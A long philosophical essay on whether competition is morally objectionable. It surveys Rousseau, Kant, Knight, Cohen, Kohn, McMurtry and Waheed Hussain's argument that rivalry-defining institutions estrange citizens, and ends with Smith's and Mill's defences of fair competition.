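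The stronger part of Rousseau's argument is a remark about the rich and powerful near the end of the *Discourse*. He says that they value what they enjoy only to the extent that others are deprived of it, and that they would stop being happy if the people stopped being miserable, even if their own position had not changed. One can object to such a person even if he never causes any misery, because other people's misery is part of what he wants. Most of Rousseau's objections to amour-propre concern its results, including deceit, revenge and domination, but this one concerns the content of the desire. It gives a secular critic an objection close to the one Aquinas made to envy, without relying on a duty to love every neighbour.

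Rousseau is still objecting to a motive. He didn't conclude that people should stop competing, and Hussain notes that Rousseau gave contests a place even in his ideal republic. In *Emile* he tells with approval the story of Pedaretus, a Spartan who stood for the council of three hundred, lost, and went home delighted that Sparta had three hundred men better than him. Pedaretus presumably wanted the office, but he didn't want the other candidates to be worse than he was.

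The tutor in *Emile* even organises races. He has charge of a lazy boy of noble birth who thinks his rank excuses him from running. On their walks the tutor puts a cake on a stone and lets two village boys race for it, and the winner eats it in front of the loser. Passers-by stop and cheer. The noble boy gets tired of watching other children eat cakes, practises in secret and demands a turn. He wins because the tutor has shortened the course and kept the best runner away. At first he eats his prizes alone, but as he gets used to winning, he often shares them with the boys he has beaten. Rousseau takes this as a lesson in where generosity comes from, and seems to mean that people are generous when they feel secure.

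This is a strange lesson from a writer so worried about comparison. The tutor claims to have given up using emulation and the desire to stand out to motivate the boy, yet he holds a ceremony for the winner and mocks the boy into running. He is more careful when he teaches drawing. He makes himself the boy's only rival, draws as badly as the boy does, and improves slowly enough that the boy can keep catching up. They put their crude early drawings in gilded frames and their good ones in plain black frames, so that each aspires to the plain frame. Both can earn one, so neither has to fail for the other to succeed.

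Immanuel Kant, who admired Rousseau, was more exact about where the desire goes wrong. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) he agrees that people judge themselves happy or unhappy only by comparison with others, but he thinks they at first want equal worth in other people's eyes. Each person wants to allow nobody superiority over him and constantly worries that others are trying to get it. This worry grows into an unjust desire to be superior oneself, as a precaution. On Kant's account, someone may start trying to outrank his neighbours because he expects them to look down on him, without ever having wanted to look down on them.

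Kant adds that rivalry does not in itself exclude mutual love. He thought that nature intended rivalry as an incentive to culture, by which he meant the development of human abilities. But vices can be grafted onto it, and he names envy, ingratitude and joy in other people's misfortunes, which he calls diabolical in their extreme forms. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he attributes ingratitude to the fear that showing gratitude puts one in the inferior position of a dependant. If Ruth had coached Karim for the interview, and he was comparing himself with her, he might resent her for the help.

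Kant's qualification separates two desires that Rousseau tends to treat as one. Karim may want the panel to treat him as no less worthy than Ruth, which Ruth can want too and the panel can grant to both, or he may want to stand above her. Only the second desire is exclusionary, and it is the only one Kant calls unjust. Several modern philosophers think Rousseau's view was closer to Kant's than it looks. John Rawls cited Kant's passage in support of this reading, and Frederick Neuhouser argues in *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love* (2008) that amour-propre causes evil only in an inflamed form, and that in a decent society people could satisfy it by respecting each other as equals.

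If that reading is right, much depends on whether people can lose a contest without feeling they have lost their equal standing. A panel that ranks Ruth above Karim as an accountant does not rank her above him as a person. Both may know this, and Karim may still go home feeling like less of a person. But then the fault is in how he, or the people around him, interpret the result, and the contest need not be wrong.

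### Whether winning is worth wanting

Someone could be free of envy and scorn and still spend his life trying to win. The American economist Frank Knight asked whether that would be a good way to live. In "The Ethics of Competition" (1923), he challenged the belief that efficiency is enough to justify an economy. Knight was not opposed to markets, and he became a leading figure of the Chicago school of economics. He thought economists could show that competition would satisfy people's wants efficiently under certain ideal conditions. Part of the essay covers how far real markets fall short of those conditions, but his main argument doesn't depend on that.

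He argued that an efficient market satisfies wants that the economy itself has helped to create, so satisfying them can't prove that the economy is good. The market also rewards people for what they own and can do, which he attributed more to inheritance and luck than to effort. Both points are about results, broadly understood to include who gets what and what sort of wants people end up with.

Knight then observed that business is a game as well as a way of satisfying wants. Many successful people go on making money long after they have enough to live on, because they enjoy the game. He therefore proposed to judge business as a game. A good game leaves the outcome uncertain, mixes skill, effort and luck in reasonable proportions, and doesn't start some players with enormous advantages. He thought business did poorly by these standards.

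Knight's last question was whether success in a contest is a worthy aim in itself, even if the contest is efficient and well matched. He compared the competitive ideal with the Greek one, in which people pursue excellent activities for their own sake in a community of friends, and with the Christian ideal of spiritual fellowship. It matched neither, and he could find no properly ethical ground for approving of competition as a motive or as a model of human relations. The best he could say for it was that it gets things done, which leaves open whether those things are worth doing.

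Competition is commonly defended by its results. Ergen and Kohl quote the economist Arthur Okun, who justified the rewards and penalties of a competitive economy as a way to encourage effort and direct it into socially productive activity. Knight could have accepted all of this. If people try to win only because contests make them productive, the goods they produce justify the effort, and winning has no value of its own.

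Still, an aim can fail to be noble without being wrong. Knight gives a reason not to organise one's life, or a civilisation, around beating other people, but he doesn't show that someone who enjoys winning at cards does anything wrong. His question also doesn't apply to Ruth, who applied to the hospital because she wanted work and a salary. He did think that the competitive economy was partly responsible for making rivalry so prominent in the character of Western peoples. That would connect the institution to the motive, but it is a causal claim, and he offered little evidence for it.

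### Other people as sources of gain or as threats

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought something was wrong with market relations even when nobody was trying to come first. *Why Not Socialism?* (2009) begins with a camping trip. A group of friends bring pots, fishing rods, canoes, a football and cards, and treat them as common property during the trip. One fishes, another cooks, and someone who hates cooking but doesn't mind washing up does that instead. Nobody keeps accounts, although people would complain if someone did nothing all week.

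Cohen then imagines the same trip run on market principles. Harry is very good at fishing, so he demands better fish than the others get. Sylvia finds a tree full of apples and will tell the others where it is only if they give her less work, more room in the tent or more bacon at breakfast. Cohen expects most readers to dislike this trip, including those who don't object to markets elsewhere.

He explained the dislike partly by a principle he called communal reciprocity. On the first trip, I serve you because you need or want my service, and you serve me for the same reason. I expect you to do your share and may stop if you don't, so this isn't pure self-sacrifice. But I value both "serving and being served", whereas someone acting on market motives serves others only to get something back and would rather get it for nothing.

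Cohen called these market motives greed and fear. A greedy person sees others as possible sources of enrichment, and a fearful one sees them as threats to his success. He thought both were horrible ways to see people, and that centuries of practice had made us used to them. Defenders of competition have described the same motives more favorably. Ergen and Kohl quote William Baumol, an economist who studied innovation, on how competing firms harness greed to serve the public interest. They also quote Okun's summary of the message people get from American institutions, "find a job or go hungry". Baumol and Cohen agree about what motivates people in markets but disagree about whether those motives are objectionable if markets supply the goods.

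Cohen's objection could apply even if bargaining and sharing produced the same outcomes. Suppose the bargaining campers ate the same dinners and did the same chores as the sharing campers, and never quarreled. He could still say that the sharing trip was better, because those campers acted for each other's sake rather than for what they would get in return. Cohen did not think this settled what to do. He admitted that nobody yet knows how to run a large economy on generosity, while we know quite well how to run one on selfishness.

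Hussain, who shares much of Cohen's unease about markets, replies that the principle would count against any arrangement that relies on incentives to get people to contribute, so it isn't really an objection to competition in particular. Suppose the hospital promised a bonus to every accountant who passed a difficult exam. Ruth and Karim could both pass and could help each other study. They would not be rivals, but they would be studying for the money, so Cohen would have the same complaint.

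The principle can also give little reason to object to real rivalry. Suppose two campers each try to catch the most fish for everyone's supper. They are competing, since only one can have the biggest catch, but both are fishing to feed the group and would happily do it for nothing. Under Cohen's principle, there is little wrong with this unless the wish to win takes over from the wish to feed their friends.

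Hussain may be a little too quick, though, because greed and fear are directed at different people. I am greedy toward the person who might buy from me, who need not be my competitor, but I am often afraid of the person who might sell to him first. To that extent, half of Cohen's complaint is about rivals. But a worker in a town with one employer may fear losing his job even if nobody else wants it, so fear doesn't always need a rival either.

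Hussain also objects that Cohen ignores how much is at stake. It makes a difference whether I see other people as a threat to my health care or only to my HBO subscription, but Cohen's principle condemns both without distinguishing how bad they are. Cohen could answer that a small fault is still a fault and that he never claimed the two were equally serious. That answer seems fair, but it leaves him with an objection to almost every paid transaction, which doesn't explain what is wrong with competition in particular.

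Like Rousseau, Cohen condemns a way of regarding other people. He would not object to Ruth's motive if she competed for the job because she wanted to manage the hospital's finances well for the patients' sake. But he would doubt that a labour market produces many applicants like her.

### Competition itself or its prizes

Kohn went further than any of these writers. In *No Contest* he argued that competition is bad in itself, that "healthy competition" is a contradiction in terms, and that it isn't enough for people to compete less fiercely or in a better spirit. He set out to refute the popular beliefs that competition is part of human nature, makes people more productive, is the best way to have fun, and builds character.

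The last three beliefs are about the results of competition. On productivity, he relied heavily on a 1981 review in which the educational psychologists David and Roger Johnson and their colleagues collected 122 studies of how people perform when they cooperate, compete or work alone. People achieved more by cooperating than by competing in 65 of the studies and less in 8, and there was no significant difference in 36. He also cited an experiment by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, in which artists judged collages by girls competing for prizes to be less creative than collages by girls who were not competing. On character, he argued that competing makes people's self-esteem depend on the next result, so winning reassures them only briefly. These are serious reasons to make classrooms less competitive.

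Kohn also argues that if one person can succeed only when another fails, each has a reason to treat the other as an obstacle and to welcome his mistakes. In musical chairs, for example, there is always one chair too few, so a child stays in the game only by leaving another child without a seat. Kohn contrasts this with a version devised by the sports psychologist Terry Orlick, in which the adults still take chairs away but the children all have to squeeze onto the ones that are left. Chairs are just as scarce in Orlick's version, but it gives a child a reason to pull her friend onto a chair, whereas the ordinary game gives her a reason to be pleased when her friend is slow to sit down.

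This argument is about the rules, so changing the players' attitudes wouldn't answer it. It applies even if the child isn't pleased and doesn't notice that she has a reason to be. That makes it more promising than the rest of Kohn's case as an objection to competition in itself. But he relies little on it alone and moves quickly to the hostility, distrust and loss of sympathy that he thinks competition causes. Psychologists can test whether it does. He also doesn't explain why it should be wrong to give people a reason to welcome each other's failures if they ignore it and remain friends. Most children who play musical chairs at birthday parties still like each other afterwards. Hussain tried to supply an explanation, but only for institutions with much higher stakes than a party game.

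The Canadian philosopher John McMurtry accepted many of the criticisms of competition but blamed one form of it, which he thought people had confused with another. In this dominant form, an organiser attaches rewards from outside the activity and gives them to one party at the expense of the others. In the other form, which he described as submerged and spontaneous, nobody imposes such rewards. Using ice hockey as his main example, he argued that violence, cheating, drug-taking, authoritarianism and sexism follow in a law-like way from the dominant form, not from competition as such.

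Comparing a professional hockey league with a few friends playing on a frozen pond illustrates his point. The friends try hard to score, and every goal for one side is a goal against the other, so they are competing by any ordinary definition. But a friend who injures the other side's best player spoils the game for himself too. In the league, the same injury may help a player's team win a title and help him get a better contract. He can get what he wants from the league without playing hockey well, which gives him a reason to use other means.

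Kohn could object that the friends on the pond can't both win, so one side's success still requires the other's failure. That is true of winning, but if the players want a hard, absorbing game, both sides can have one, whatever the score.

Rousseau's stories are hard to reconcile with McMurtry's view that external rewards make competition harmful. The villagers who danced around the tree had no league or prize money, yet they became vain and envious. McMurtry might say that esteem was their external reward, but nobody imposed it on them, and it is hard to imagine how any organiser could stop people from noticing who sings best. The boys who raced for cakes did have the kind of reward that McMurtry blames, since one boy ate while the other watched, and they tripped each other and pushed pebbles into each other's way. The tutor dealt with this by starting them from different points at equal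 distances from the cake, which turned the race into what Agmon would call a parallel competition. He kept the prize, and his pupil became more generous while still competing for it. A made-up story is hardly evidence, but this one describes something that plainly can happen, and McMurtry's claim about law-like consequences would have to allow for it.

McMurtry's argument is therefore also about results, although he thinks they follow reliably from the structure. He doesn't condemn competing, and he thinks the rewards produce the players' bad motives. If he is right, a hockey league could remedy the problem by ending prize money, and it could still play hockey. This remedy is less use to Ruth and Karim. Their competition has an external and exclusive reward because its whole point is the job, so the hospital can't remove the reward and keep the competition. It could only fill the post some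 other way.

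## The objection to institutions that set people against each other

If the hospital fills its vacancy by interview, one of the two applicants will lose, but how much that person loses depends partly on how the country provides health care. In a country where people get health insurance through their jobs, Karim goes home without a salary or health cover for his family. In a country with a public health service, he can see a doctor whether or not he gets the job. Hussain thinks something is wrong in the first country, even if the interviews are fair and everyone has the usual freedoms, because people there can get something they badly need only by carrying out a plan that keeps others from getting it.

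Hussain didn't oppose competition, which he thought can encourage people to develop their talents, put qualified candidates in important jobs and direct resources to useful work. He also accepted that free people will often get in each other's way, because they pursue ways of life that can't all succeed together, and he thought freedom was worth this. His former student Hamish Russell gives the same account in an interview with Young (2022), in *Does Our Academic System Unnecessarily Pit People Against Each Other?*, and adds that Hussain saw nothing wrong with a friendly tennis match. Hussain wanted to explain why competition is often permissible but has moral limits. He thought political philosophers had missed part of the explanation because they judged institutions mainly by liberty and equality.

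### When rules make people rivals

Hussain defines an institution as a set of rules that the members of a group are obligated to follow, partly because the other members follow them. In a rivalry-defining arrangement, at least two members would interfere with each other's plans even if everyone was rational, understood the rules and obeyed them.

The two patients who need the same kidney are rivals in this sense if they play tennis for it, but not if their community holds a lottery, even though the kidney is equally scarce in both cases. Hussain makes the same point about goods that people value by comparison. Suppose people value a house only for being bigger than others, and the government assigns finished houses by lottery. Few people can have the biggest houses, but nobody can get one by outdoing a neighbour. If rivalry comes from the rules, people can reduce it by changing them.

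Most games are rivalry-defining arrangements, and he has no complaint about them. He is concerned with institutions that are also "substantially engulfing", which means that their rules determine who gets important goods that every member has reason to want, and that members are not supposed to be free to leave or dissolve the group whenever they like. A country's laws on property, inheritance, taxes and public services meet both conditions, since food, shelter and medicine depend on them and few people can easily move abroad.

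The condition about leaving covers moral ties as well as practical obstacles. Hussain counts a marriage as a group of this kind, because spouses buy houses together and shouldn't divorce over who takes out the rubbish. He also counts a university department, which is more doubtful. A physicist may leave as soon as another university offers her a job, and her colleagues will usually congratulate her. But she would probably have to win another competition to get that offer, so the freedom to leave may not help her much.

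### Four ways of awarding tenure

Hussain's main example is a competition for tenure, a permanent university post. Russell told Young that Hussain was himself up for tenure while the article was under review.

In Hussain's example, a physics department has two junior professors, A and B, who work in separate subfields. Under the first scheme, S1, each gets tenure if she makes a significant contribution to her field, whatever happens to the other. The department can afford to keep both, and each has a 50% chance. The department then merges the two posts into one and promises it to whoever makes the more important contribution. Under this scheme, S2, each still has a 50% chance.

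Under S1, A can help B with a paper and be delighted when a good journal accepts it, because B's success does her no harm. Under S2, every good paper that A publishes brings B closer to losing her post, and if A slows down for B's sake, she is more likely to lose her own. Each therefore has a powerful reason to ignore what her work is doing to the other. Hussain calls this acting with disregard, and distinguishes it from hoping that the other fails. He thinks the department mistreats them both by adopting S2, although neither has a worse chance than before.

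Agmon would call S2 a parallel competition, since neither physicist can spoil the other's experiments. If Hussain is right, competitors can have a complaint about the rules even when nobody attacks or hampers anyone else's work.

Unfairness doesn't explain what is wrong with S2, because the department judges both candidates by relevant standards and favours neither. Inequality seems a more promising explanation, because S2 always produces one winner and one loser, whereas under S1 both candidates may get tenure or both may fail. Hussain devised another pair of schemes to test this explanation.

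Under S3, as under S1, each candidate gets tenure if she meets a standard, which now covers teaching as well as research. Each again has a 50% chance. Under S4, a candidate who beats the other in both research and teaching gets tenure and the other does not. If each is better at one of the two, the department asks the dean to approve two posts, and the dean is equally likely to approve both or reject both. The candidates are evenly matched, so each has a 25% chance of winning outright. In the remaining 50% of cases the dean decides, which gives a 25% chance that both get tenure and a 25% chance that neither does. Each candidate therefore has a 50% chance in total, 25% from winning outright and 25% from the dean's approval.

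The table compares the four schemes, assuming that under S1 and S3 each candidate's chance of meeting the standard does not depend on whether the other meets it.

| Scheme | Chance for each candidate | Both get tenure | Only one does | Neither does | One's good work sets the other back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | No |
| S2 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| S3 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | No |
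| S4 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | Yes |

No one could tell from the results alone which of a thousand such departments had used S3 and which had used S4. But under S4, B may lose her post because A published one more paper, which never happens under S3. Hussain thinks S4 has the same defect as S2, and infers that the defect doesn't lie in who ends up with what. He compares it to fighting, since each candidate can get ahead only by damaging the other's prospects.

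The comparison doesn't isolate rivalry, because S4 has other faults. Two brilliant physicists may both lose their posts on the dean's decision, while the less bad of two poor ones may get tenure. A reader who dislikes S4 may be reacting to that. The dean could remove the rivalry by tossing a separate coin for each candidate, which would leave all the percentages in the table unchanged. Few physicists would prefer this, since it would ignore their work. Rivalry may still be a fault in S4, but if so, people often have good reason to accept it.

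Hussain also argues that S2 is wrong even if it doesn't make colleagues cold or hostile. He imagines that A and B are such good friends that S2 won't change how they feel or behave towards each other. At a faculty meeting, someone argues that the department may therefore adopt S2. Hussain thinks A could rightly answer that their friendship doesn't give the department permission to pit them against each other. He infers that the fault lies in the reasons people have under the rules to disregard each other, even if they never act on those reasons.

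People who judge rules by their effects are most likely to reject this step. They could say that the department was wrong only if it put the friendship at risk. Hussain's best answer is an analogy. A Roman emperor puts two citizens in an arena with one exit and announces that only one may leave. He doesn't order them to fight, but as soon as one heads for the door, the other has to run for it too. Most people would agree that the emperor has wronged them, and that their fondness for each other wouldn't excuse him. However, he has also put two lives in danger, which would be wrong even without a race, so the analogy can't show how much of the wrong comes from setting them against each other.

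In another version of the tenure case, A and B work on different floors and never meet, but each can hear the other through the ventilation system, cheering when things go well and sobbing when they don't. Hussain thinks S2 is just as objectionable here, and he adds in a footnote that it would be even if neither knew how her work affected the other. He needs this result because most citizens never meet the people they compete with. He describes taking his daughter to the park, knowing that other parents were hiring tutors and saving money so that their children could one day beat her to a decent job. He would have to do some of the same things to help her beat their children, and other children in towns he had never visited.

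### Solidarity and estrangement

Unlike Kohn, Hussain still has to explain why it is wrong to give people reasons to disregard each other. His explanation, which he calls the Estrangement Account, depends on what those people owe each other.

He begins with relational ideals, which are standards for how people in a certain relationship should treat each other and what they should care about. Family members, for example, should celebrate each other's birthdays and graduations, and should do so because these events matter to them. Such an ideal can apply to people who didn't choose the relationship, such as children in a family.

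Some of these ideals require solidarity. People show solidarity in a project when they treat each other's successes and failures in it as reasons to feel and act, much as they treat their own. Hussain thinks that neighbours owe each other solidarity in maintaining a good home for their families. If a brushfire threatens one family's house, the neighbours should worry, help to save it, and be relieved when the fire is out. The ideal doesn't require them to care about that house as much as their own, or to care about each other's careers.

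Estrangement is the failure of solidarity between people whose relationship requires it. Neighbours who watch someone's house burn with indifference are estranged from that person, and so are neighbours who hope it burns down. Hussain thinks an institution's rules must be consistent with people caring about each other as they should, but he doesn't think the institution has to make them care.

This leads him to two limits on substantially engulfing institutions. The first comes from what he calls basic humanity, the minimal solidarity that all people owe each other in staying alive and physically unharmed. For example, anyone who sees a stranger running from an avalanche should be anxious for her and relieved if she escapes. Hussain therefore thinks it is always wrong for such an institution to give people serious reasons for estrangement over survival or bodily integrity, as the emperor's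 arena does. He says little more about this limit because he thinks today's liberal democracies mostly respect it.

The other, more demanding limit applies when members of a group owe each other solidarity in some further project. In that case, the rules must not give them serious reasons to become estranged from each other in that project. Mild reasons are acceptable, which is why Hussain compares a good society to a poker game among friends who keep the stakes low.

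Hussain illustrates this with a married couple who play Scrabble. At first they play for fun, when both feel like it. Then they begin to bet on who will wash the dishes, and the stakes rise until the one with the worse record will have to give up work if they have children. Refusing to play counts as losing. Spouses should want each other's careers to go well, but now each can protect her own only by playing to win, whatever happens to the other's. The rules of Scrabble haven't changed, and he objects only because so much has come to depend on the result and neither can refuse to play.

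He treats S2 the same way. He believes colleagues in a department should share in each other's professional hopes, and S2 gives A and B serious reasons not to. Someone who thinks colleagues owe each other only honesty and courtesy can accept everything he says about estrangement and still see nothing wrong with S2. Hussain acknowledges that his account needs a convincing description of the solidarity each relationship requires, and that he provides only a sketch.

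Drawing on Rawls, he holds that citizens owe each other solidarity in securing primary social goods, which are liberty, opportunity, authority, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. These goods are useful to almost anyone, whatever she wants to do in life. A citizen needn't care whether a stranger finishes writing a novel, but if a minority is struggling to protect its basic liberties, other citizens should worry about the threat, help to resist it, and feel relieved when it has passed.

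### The labour market and two remedies

Hussain applies this to a society in which people have to earn an income and buy private health insurance, and there are fewer jobs than people looking for them. In getting health care for her family, each person makes it harder for others to get it for theirs. Health care matters to opportunity, since someone with an untreated illness may be unable to work or look after her children. Citizens therefore have serious reasons to disregard each other in a project in which they owe each other solidarity. Hussain calls this a moral defect in the labour market, in addition to any violation of a right to health care.

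He is judging background institutions, so he doesn't blame Ruth for applying, and he wouldn't mainly blame the hospital panel either. He says that labour market competition exists because the law gives employers control of important resources and lets them hire and fire for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory, and that the rules on taxes and public services determine how much depends on having a job. He could accept the competition between Ruth and Karim if both would have health care and a decent income whoever got the post.

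One remedy is to stop distributing important goods by competition. Hussain's example is a college system that sets a minimum exam score and guarantees a place to everyone who reaches it. The government sets aside money for each expected student, adds more if more students qualify than expected, and saves what is left over if fewer do. Many applicants, perhaps most, may fail, but nobody fails because someone else passed. A system that funds a fixed number of places and gives them to the highest scorers could be just as fair, but each student who gets in takes a place that another could have had.

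California came close to the first system under its 1960 Master Plan for Higher Education. The top 12.5% of public high school students were eligible for the University of California and the top 33.3% for the California State University, so students competed for those places. But any adult resident who could benefit from teaching was eligible for a community college, however well other people had done. Hussain says California has since abandoned core elements of the plan.

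A guarantee like this works only if the government can provide more of the good, and a hospital with one vacancy can't. Drissen and Engelen, who accept Hussain's account but think it incomplete, change S1 to deal with this. In their version the department can afford only one post, and if both physicists reach the standard, a coin toss decides between them. They say, correctly, that each then has her own path to the standard, but her chance of getting the post still depends on how the other does. If A reaches the standard, she is certain of the post when B fails and has only an even chance when B passes, so she still has a reason to welcome B's failure. The chances also differ from those in Hussain's version. If each has a 50% chance of reaching the standard, each has only a 37.5% chance of the post. Each can have a 50% chance of the post only if both are certain to pass, and then the scheme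 is a lottery. It seems that a department with only one post can't reward merit in this way without some rivalry.

Hussain's other remedy is to keep the competition but lower the stakes by limiting both what losers can lose and what winners can gain. The state could guarantee everyone basic health care and limit the quality of care that people can buy with their earnings. People would then compete for shorter waits and better tests, but nobody would have to beat anyone else to get basic treatment. Drissen and Engelen endorse this remedy and think the limit on losses matters most, because people can bear losing a job more easily if they can live decently while they look for another.

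Hussain recommends similar limits on competition for authority. In a country with a bill of rights and a separation of powers, people who lose an election may lose control of taxes or planning rules, but not of their bodies or their religion. At work, the losers in the labour market may spend most of their waking hours taking orders from the winners. He suggests reducing this difference in authority through collective bargaining, limits on working hours, and German-style codetermination, in which employees share in running their companies. He thinks that with enough measures of this kind, a society can keep its markets, and people can compete for bigger houses and more lavish holidays. He doesn't say exactly how low the stakes must be, so people who accept his account could disagree widely about that.

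### Lost wealth, incentives and selection

If a society has lowered the stakes as Hussain recommends, it may seem irrational for it to refuse a reform that would raise them again but make everyone richer. Hussain replies that the morality of institutions is not fundamentally about how well off people are. He imagines a hiring scheme that keeps women or minorities out of positions of authority and makes everyone richer, including the people it excludes. The scheme would still be wrong, because citizens couldn't justify it to each other on reasonable terms.

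This reply shows that greater wealth doesn't justify every arrangement. But the discriminatory scheme publicly marks some people as inferior, which gives them an obvious complaint, while a fair competition marks no one that way. If every citizen understood the reform and wanted it, it would be hard to say who was mistreated. Hussain could answer that friends can agree to raise the stakes of their poker game and still be mistaken about their friendship. That is plausible, but it sounds more like a reason to hesitate than a requirement to refuse.

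A related objection is that his view demands too much, because societies need competition to make people work. Hussain points out that people will also work for rewards that don't depend on beating anyone, as students do when they have to reach a fixed score. His view also leaves room for competitive markets, which would still provide incentives. Competition also leads people to spend money on advertising that tells customers nothing, collect qualifications merely to stay ahead, and promote themselves when they could be doing something useful. Long-term growth depends on scientific breakthroughs, and he argues that scientists need some protection from competitive pressure to collaborate and share information.

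He admits that the economic effects of reducing competition are a complicated empirical question. His simplest evidence is that many European social democracies restrict competition and still do well in science, culture and business. This makes it unlikely that moderate limits would be disastrous, but those countries might have been richer without them.

Other critics say that only competition can find the right person for an important job. Hussain replies that an institution can select people by their qualifications without making them compete. Military conscription, for example, selects people by age and fitness but gives them no legitimate way to change their own or anyone else's chances of being chosen. His other examples include the choice of scientists for the Manhattan Project and the MacArthur Foundation's "genius grants".

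Conscription is his best example, because an army needs thousands of people who are fit enough and doesn't have to find the fittest. The grants are less convincing. If scientists know that a foundation rewards the most original people it can find, each has some reason to look more original than the others, even if nobody applies. The hospital could also hire without applications, by studying the records of local accountants and telephoning Ruth. That would spare Karim the interview, but if he knew that every hospital hired this way, he might feel that he was competing with Ruth every day of his career.

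### Whether citizens owe each other solidarity

Much of Hussain's case depends on the claim that citizens owe each other something like what neighbours owe each other. Many people would deny this. They obey the law, pay their taxes and wish strangers well, but don't think they have a duty to feel anything when a stranger in another city loses a job.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy*, solidarity among members of a group usually requires them to have roughly similar attitudes towards each other. Its example is two Danes who are both committed to overthrowing an occupier and willing to help each other fight. Citizens of a large country in peacetime may have no such common purpose, and some of them dislike each other intensely. Hussain can reply that he is describing how citizens should regard each other, just as brothers who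 have quarrelled may still owe each other a brother's concern. But he then has to explain where the duty comes from. He says that people are fellow citizens because of facts such as being born in the same territory and maintaining a common legal system. Those facts might explain why citizens should obey the same laws, but it is less clear why they would require one job-seeker to care about another's search.

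His example of the threatened minority doesn't settle the matter either. Most people would agree that citizens should be troubled when fellow citizens are losing their liberties. But many would be troubled by the same thing in a foreign country, which suggests that they are responding to injustice rather than to a tie between citizens. A fair competition for jobs needn't involve injustice.

Hussain aims his strongest argument at philosophers who already believe in civic friendship. Rawls thought that citizens should justify their votes on important political questions with reasons that people of other religions and philosophies could reasonably accept. Hussain finds it hard to believe that people owe each other this much consideration when they vote, but may knowingly wreck each other's livelihoods when they go to work. "If we are civic friends, then we are civic friends", he writes, in economic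 life as well as politics.

One can avoid this argument by giving a different reason for the duty that Rawls described. Voters use the power of the state to coerce each other, and some philosophers think that respect for persons is enough to explain why they should offer each other acceptable reasons for doing so. Ruth doesn't coerce Karim when she applies for a job, so someone who takes this view can treat politics and work differently without contradiction. Hussain might answer that the law of property and employment is also coercive, and that citizens vote for it. They would then have a duty to justify the rules of the labour market to each other, but they could perhaps do so by showing that the rules are fair, without showing that they are friendly.

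Readers who accept civic solidarity may still doubt that large competitions obstruct it. Hussain's examples mostly involve two people, while real labour markets involve millions. In *The more the merrier*, an undated talk at Oxford, Kendall argues that the number of competitors is decisive. If a university admits only the better of two applicants, Ann can't root for Barb, because Barb's success means Ann's failure. With four competitors, Kendall argues, each can have some solidarity with each of the others, and with about a hundred the solidarity is almost complete. He concludes that institutions which set many people against each other have no moral defect of this kind.

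Suppose half the applicants get in, each with an equal chance. With two applicants, Ann's chance falls from 50% to zero if Barb gets a place. With four, it falls to about 33%, and with a hundred, only to about 49.5%. In the largest group, Ann loses almost nothing by wishing Barb well, or even by helping her study.

Hussain had died by March 2021, when Ronzoni (2021) reported in *Free Access Work by Waheed Hussain* that publishers were opening his work to readers in his memory, so a reply to Kendall has to come from what he wrote. He could reply that whether Ann can root for Barb is the wrong test. In a lottery for one kidney, neither patient can root for the other without hoping to lose, yet Hussain has no objection to the lottery. He objects when people have reason to keep going regardless of how their own efforts affect others. If Ann studies harder and gets in, someone else stays out,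 whether there were two applicants or a hundred. With a hundred, she threatens each of the other ninety-nine only slightly, but together they still lose one place. Kendall could answer that Ann then has hardly any reason to disregard anyone in particular. The disagreement therefore depends on whether citizens owe solidarity only to each other as individuals, or also to whoever loses the place.

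## The view that fair competitors do not wrong each other

Karim would have got the accountant's job if Ruth had not applied, but it doesn't follow that she wronged him by leaving him worse off. He wanted the job and had a fair chance of getting it, but it was never his. If she had stolen his wallet, he could have demanded it back, whereas he has nothing to demand back when the panel prefers her. Even someone who accepts Hussain's criticism of labour markets can agree that Karim has no complaint against Ruth.

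Roman lawyers called such a loss *damnum sine injuria*, damage without a legal wrong. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Nicolas Cornell quotes in *Competition Wrongs* (2020), thought that people who are responsible for their own lives must accept the "inevitability and permissibility of competition harm". A maker of mousetraps has no right to his customers, so a rival who attracts them with a better mousetrap does him no wrong. The second mill disrupted the livelihood of Rav Huna's miller, but Dworkin would presumably have said that this did not wrong him, because the customers did not belong to him.

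Cornell thinks this reasoning is incomplete, because people can wrong each other without violating a prior right. Suppose a baker falsely tells his customers that his bread is organic. He lies only to them, and the honest baker across the street had no right to their business. Yet when they leave her shop for his, she seems to have a complaint of her own. One could reply that she has a right not to lose customers through fraud, but the only support for that right seems to be the judgment that he has wronged her. So Ruth may have wronged Karim even though he had no claim to the job. Her defenders also have to show that she did nothing wrong in how she got it, or in competing for it at all.

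### Smith's runner and Mill's examination

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith compares the fair competitor to a runner. In the race for wealth and honours, a man may "strain every nerve and every muscle, in order to outstrip all his competitors", but he may not "justle" them or throw them down. Smith judged conduct by how an impartial spectator would feel about it. Spectators sympathise with a man who works harder for his own happiness than for anyone else's. They turn against him when he trips a rival, because they regard the rival as his equal and can't share the self-love that made him do it.

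Jütten (2023), in *Competition and Justice in Adam Smith*, connects the runner to Smith's view that justice mainly requires people not to injure each other. Justice protects people's lives, their property and what others have promised them, and a person can often satisfy it by sitting still. Smith thought no society could survive without such rules, but he also called them sacred, and Jütten infers that their ultimate justification is the value of the people they protect. On this reading, a runner who touches nobody is innocent whether or not the race benefits the country. This holds even if he had a head start, because Smith's fair play requires impartial rules, not equal opportunity.

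The comparison with a race works best for what Agmon calls parallel competition. In a trial, each barrister's job is to knock down the other's case, so only the rules can settle what counts as jostling. The same is true of a price war. Most spectators of the race for wealth are also competing in it, and Jütten argues that competition can damage the sympathy on which Smith's account of justice depends, by setting people against each other and corrupting their judgement.

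John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may interfere with conduct that harms other people's interests, but he denied that such harm always justifies interference. He admitted that successful competitors harm the losers, since whoever succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from the losers' "wasted exertion" and "disappointment". But he argued that society recognises no legal or moral right to be spared this kind of suffering, and interferes only when someone has won by fraud, treachery or force.

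Mill's reason is that it is better for the general interest if people pursue their aims without being deterred by the disappointment they cause. He defended free trade in the same way. Because trade affects other people, he thought society was entitled in principle to regulate it. He thought restrictions were wrong only because they failed to produce the results their supporters wanted.

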